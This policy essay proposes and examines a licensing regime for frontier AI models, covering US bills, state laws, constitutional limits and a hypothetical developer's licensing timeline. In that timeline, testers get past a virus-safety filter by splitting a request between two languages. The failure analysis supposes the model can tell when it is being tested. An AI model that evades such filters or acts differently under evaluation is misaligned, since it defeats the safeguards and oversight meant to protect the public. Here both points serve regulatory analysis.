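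Waiting for permission to train could be expensive. A run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations costs about $560 million at the rental price used earlier. If the run takes 100 days, each day the chips sit idle costs $5.6 million. The developer can avoid most of this cost by applying while the chips are still being used for other work.

The gate before internal use is the hardest to define, because testing a model gradually turns into using it. A workable rule might require permission before a model can change the company's code or run experiments outside a sealed environment. This gate is becoming more important as AI does more of the research at leading companies, because a model that helps design its successor can affect the public even if it is never sold.

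OpenAI already has its own version of the last two gates. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A regulator could time its decisions to match such reviews, so that a developer would prepare most of the evidence only once. But OpenAI can waive its own rules, and it decides what counts as safe enough.

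### What Congress is considering

The most detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. The very largest would have to hire private verifiers to judge whether their safety measures were adequate.

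The bill licenses the verifiers but not the models. A developer could release a model without approval, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend it if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

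Two details of the FRONTIER Act would weaken it. Officials could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, although the compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year. A developer also counts as "large" only if it has both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue wouldn't need a safety framework.

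*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain unsafe models. Developers could challenge a decision in court. If developers may sell a model unless officials object, the scheme is closer to Biber and Ruhl's notice-of-intent system than to a licence.

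Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a licence. Under their bill, developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Development of advanced AI would stop until the department had written its rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as matching human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale arguably do that, so the ban might leave the department with few advanced models to license.

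In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) posted the September letter about the secret White House framework. ARI's own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have government examiners check whether developers follow their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are good enough. Private verifiers could later help check that developers follow the frameworks, but could never take over judging the frameworks themselves.

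| Proposal | Trigger | Standard | Reviewer | Deadline | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger firms | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest firms | None before release; verifiers report at least every six months | Emergency suspension only |
| Senate draft | The most advanced abilities | A duty to design against catastrophic risks | Still in dispute | None reported | Can block a release |
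| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier models | Federal safety requirements | Outside reviewers | None announced | Emergency power only |
| Sanders–Casar bill | "Advanced" AI, as the new department defines it | Rules the department would write | The new department | None announced | Can refuse public release |
| ARI blueprint | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year spent on training | Minimum federal standards, which can't become less protective | Government examiners, later joined by private ones | Emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Emergency orders, and a halt while a safeguard is in dispute |

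None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The Senate negotiators had not published a text at that point, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November. The Sanders–Casar bill (H.R. 10538) was gaining support after the November elections, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January has to start again in the next one, in which Democrats will have the majority.

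The states have moved faster but have required less. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours and put a new office in charge of oversight. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These laws help outsiders see what a developer has promised, but ARI points out that they don't guarantee the promises are adequate.

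Congress could override state laws on frontier AI developers. According to Policy Gradients, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 300-page draft that drew heavy criticism for displacing state rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would still stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, while the SAFE AI Act would let states go further than the federal rules.

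### Objections and replies

Developers may change a model several times during a single review. A regulator could instead license the developer's safety process and check it continuously. The private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would carry out such checks, and would have to report within seven days if they found that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held. However, a developer that released a model every two months could release three between six-monthly reports. Agreeing changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software, would let developers release routine updates without delay but would not permit them to add new abilities.

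Another objection is that the tests aren't good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that one blueprint for federal rules depends on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. This is a serious problem for a regulator that wants proof of safety, because tests are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. But if a test shows that a model can guide an amateur through making a virus, the regulator can refuse permission even if the test is imperfect. A licence based on current tests would therefore prevent some bad releases, as long as nobody treats a pass as a guarantee of safety.

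Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the model and models trained on its outputs, but it would do little about anonymous copies on computers abroad. Yet the bill treats publishing weights as a change that the developer must report but does not need permission to make, even though this is the kind of release that most needs approval in advance.

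A licence can cover foreign companies that sell access to their models in the United States, and American data centres that host foreign models, but it can't stop Americans from downloading a model or attackers from using one in another country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation to slow Chinese developers down, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Those measures might gain time, but only an international agreement would deal with the problem directly. Without one, a domestic licence is most useful when American developers are well ahead of foreign ones, because refusing to license a model then keeps its capabilities from attackers for longer.

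Officials may also use a licence to punish companies they dislike. The FRONTIER Act responds to this risk by requiring a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary must justify an initial order, and written findings for a final one. It would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still restrict a model by giving a different reason, such as foreign spying. The Secretary could also overrule the department's head of AI security.

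Limits on officials can also go too far. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill from Anthropic might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### Constitutional limits

American courts are especially suspicious of licences for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must justify each ban, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to export licences for encryption software and ruled against the government. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never decided the question because the government relaxed the rules.

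It is unclear whether model weights count as speech. People can't read them as they read source code, but a developer that publishes weights for researchers has a stronger free-speech claim than one that sells access to a chatbot. The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because an initial emergency order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges. ARI's 72-hour limit is much closer to what the Supreme Court required of film censors.

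Congress also has to clearly grant the power to license frontier AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. An AI licence based on an old export law is therefore legally much weaker than one based on a new statute.

The 2024 ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy* held that people facing fines for securities fraud are entitled to a jury, so an AI regulator might not be able to impose similar fines by itself. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having government lawyers seek its fines in court. Legal limits on the powers of private bodies are another reason for a government official to make the final decision on each licence.

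### One possible design

This design is for a new American statute, with the first thresholds set for 2028. Developers would register any training run above 10²⁵ operations. The government would test each resulting model for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and acting without human control. Only models with such an ability would need a licence, whatever the developer's size. The regulator would also have to approve any run above 10²⁶ operations before it started, and could refuse only because of poor security. Each January, both thresholds would fall to a sixth of their previous level unless the regulator published reasons for a different figure.

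To get a licence, the developer would submit a safety case for each dangerous ability. The combined evidence would have to be at least 100 times as likely if the model were safe as if it were unsafe. Government staff would run the most sensitive tests. Private testers would do much of the rest, but the regulator would choose them and pay them from developers' fees, so testers wouldn't lose business for being strict.

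The regulator would have 28 days to decide on training, 14 on internal use and 45 on release. It could pause a deadline only for a fault it had described in writing. If it missed a deadline, it would refund the fee, and a named official would have to decide within another 14 days. The model would stay off the market until the official decided. A refused developer would get written reasons, a hearing within ten days and a fast appeal to a court. An emergency order against a licensed model would lapse after 72 hours unless a court extended it.

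Publishing the weights would need separate permission. Testers would first remove the model's safeguards, because other people could do the same.

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, builds a model called Heron under these rules.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2028 | Larkfield registers a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations and submits its security plan |
| 31 January | The regulator permits training, on condition that the test computers have no internet access |
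| 1 March to 9 June | Larkfield trains Heron |
| 12 June | Government testers start work |
| 26 June | They report that Heron can help an amateur to make a virus, so it needs a licence. The regulator lets 300 vetted employees use it |
| 10 July | Larkfield submits its safety case for release |
| 31 July | Testers get past the virus filter by splitting a request between two languages, and the regulator stops the clock on day 21 |
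| 14 August | Larkfield submits a better filter, and the clock restarts |
| 7 September | The regulator licenses Heron as an online service but does not allow Larkfield to publish the weights |
| 13 November | A customer reports a new way past the filter. The regulator suspends answers about viruses, and a court extends the order |
| 20 November | Larkfield fixes the filter, and the regulator lifts the order |

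Without a licence, Larkfield might have released Heron on 10 July after a month of its own tests. The licensing process therefore delayed the release by 59 days, including 14 to fix a real fault and 45 for the review. If each month of delay costs Larkfield and its customers $400 million in total, the review cost $600 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the review is worth the $600 million if it reduces the probability of one by at least 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,700.

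### Where it would fail

Even a 5% chance that Heron can tell when it is being tested would make the required ratio of 100 to 1 impossible to achieve, and the design would fail. The regulator would then have to refuse every model with a dangerous ability, accept weaker evidence, or find other evidence, such as from a reliable method of examining the model's internal workings. Without such a method, the regulator would be under great pressure to treat weaker evidence as sufficient.

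If a foreign laboratory published the weights of an equally capable model on 1 August, holding Heron back would protect very few people, but Larkfield's customers would still have to wait. If the regulator approved any model that added little to the existing danger, one reckless release abroad would lower the standard for every later American model. The FRONTIER Act partly prevents this by excluding other AI models from the test of whether dangerous information is already public. That keeps the standard stable, but it may also keep useful products off the market after the danger has spread.

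A competitor could also copy Heron's abilities cheaply. In October it might use Heron's answers to train a smaller model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the registration threshold. The threshold would drop to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in January 2029, but the copy could have been on sale for three months by then. The regulator would need the power to test any model it had good reason to suspect, whatever its size.

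If four developers applied in the same fortnight and the regulator had enough staff for only two reviews at a time, two developers would wait an extra 45 days or get a hurried review. The regulator could borrow testers from national laboratories, but only if those testers had already trained for this kind of work.

The appeals would also correct only false refusals. Larkfield would sue over a false refusal, but it would have no reason to challenge a false approval, and the people in danger might not know about it. Publishing the objections of any specialist who voted to refuse would help outsiders notice a false approval, but it would not give them a way to stop the release.
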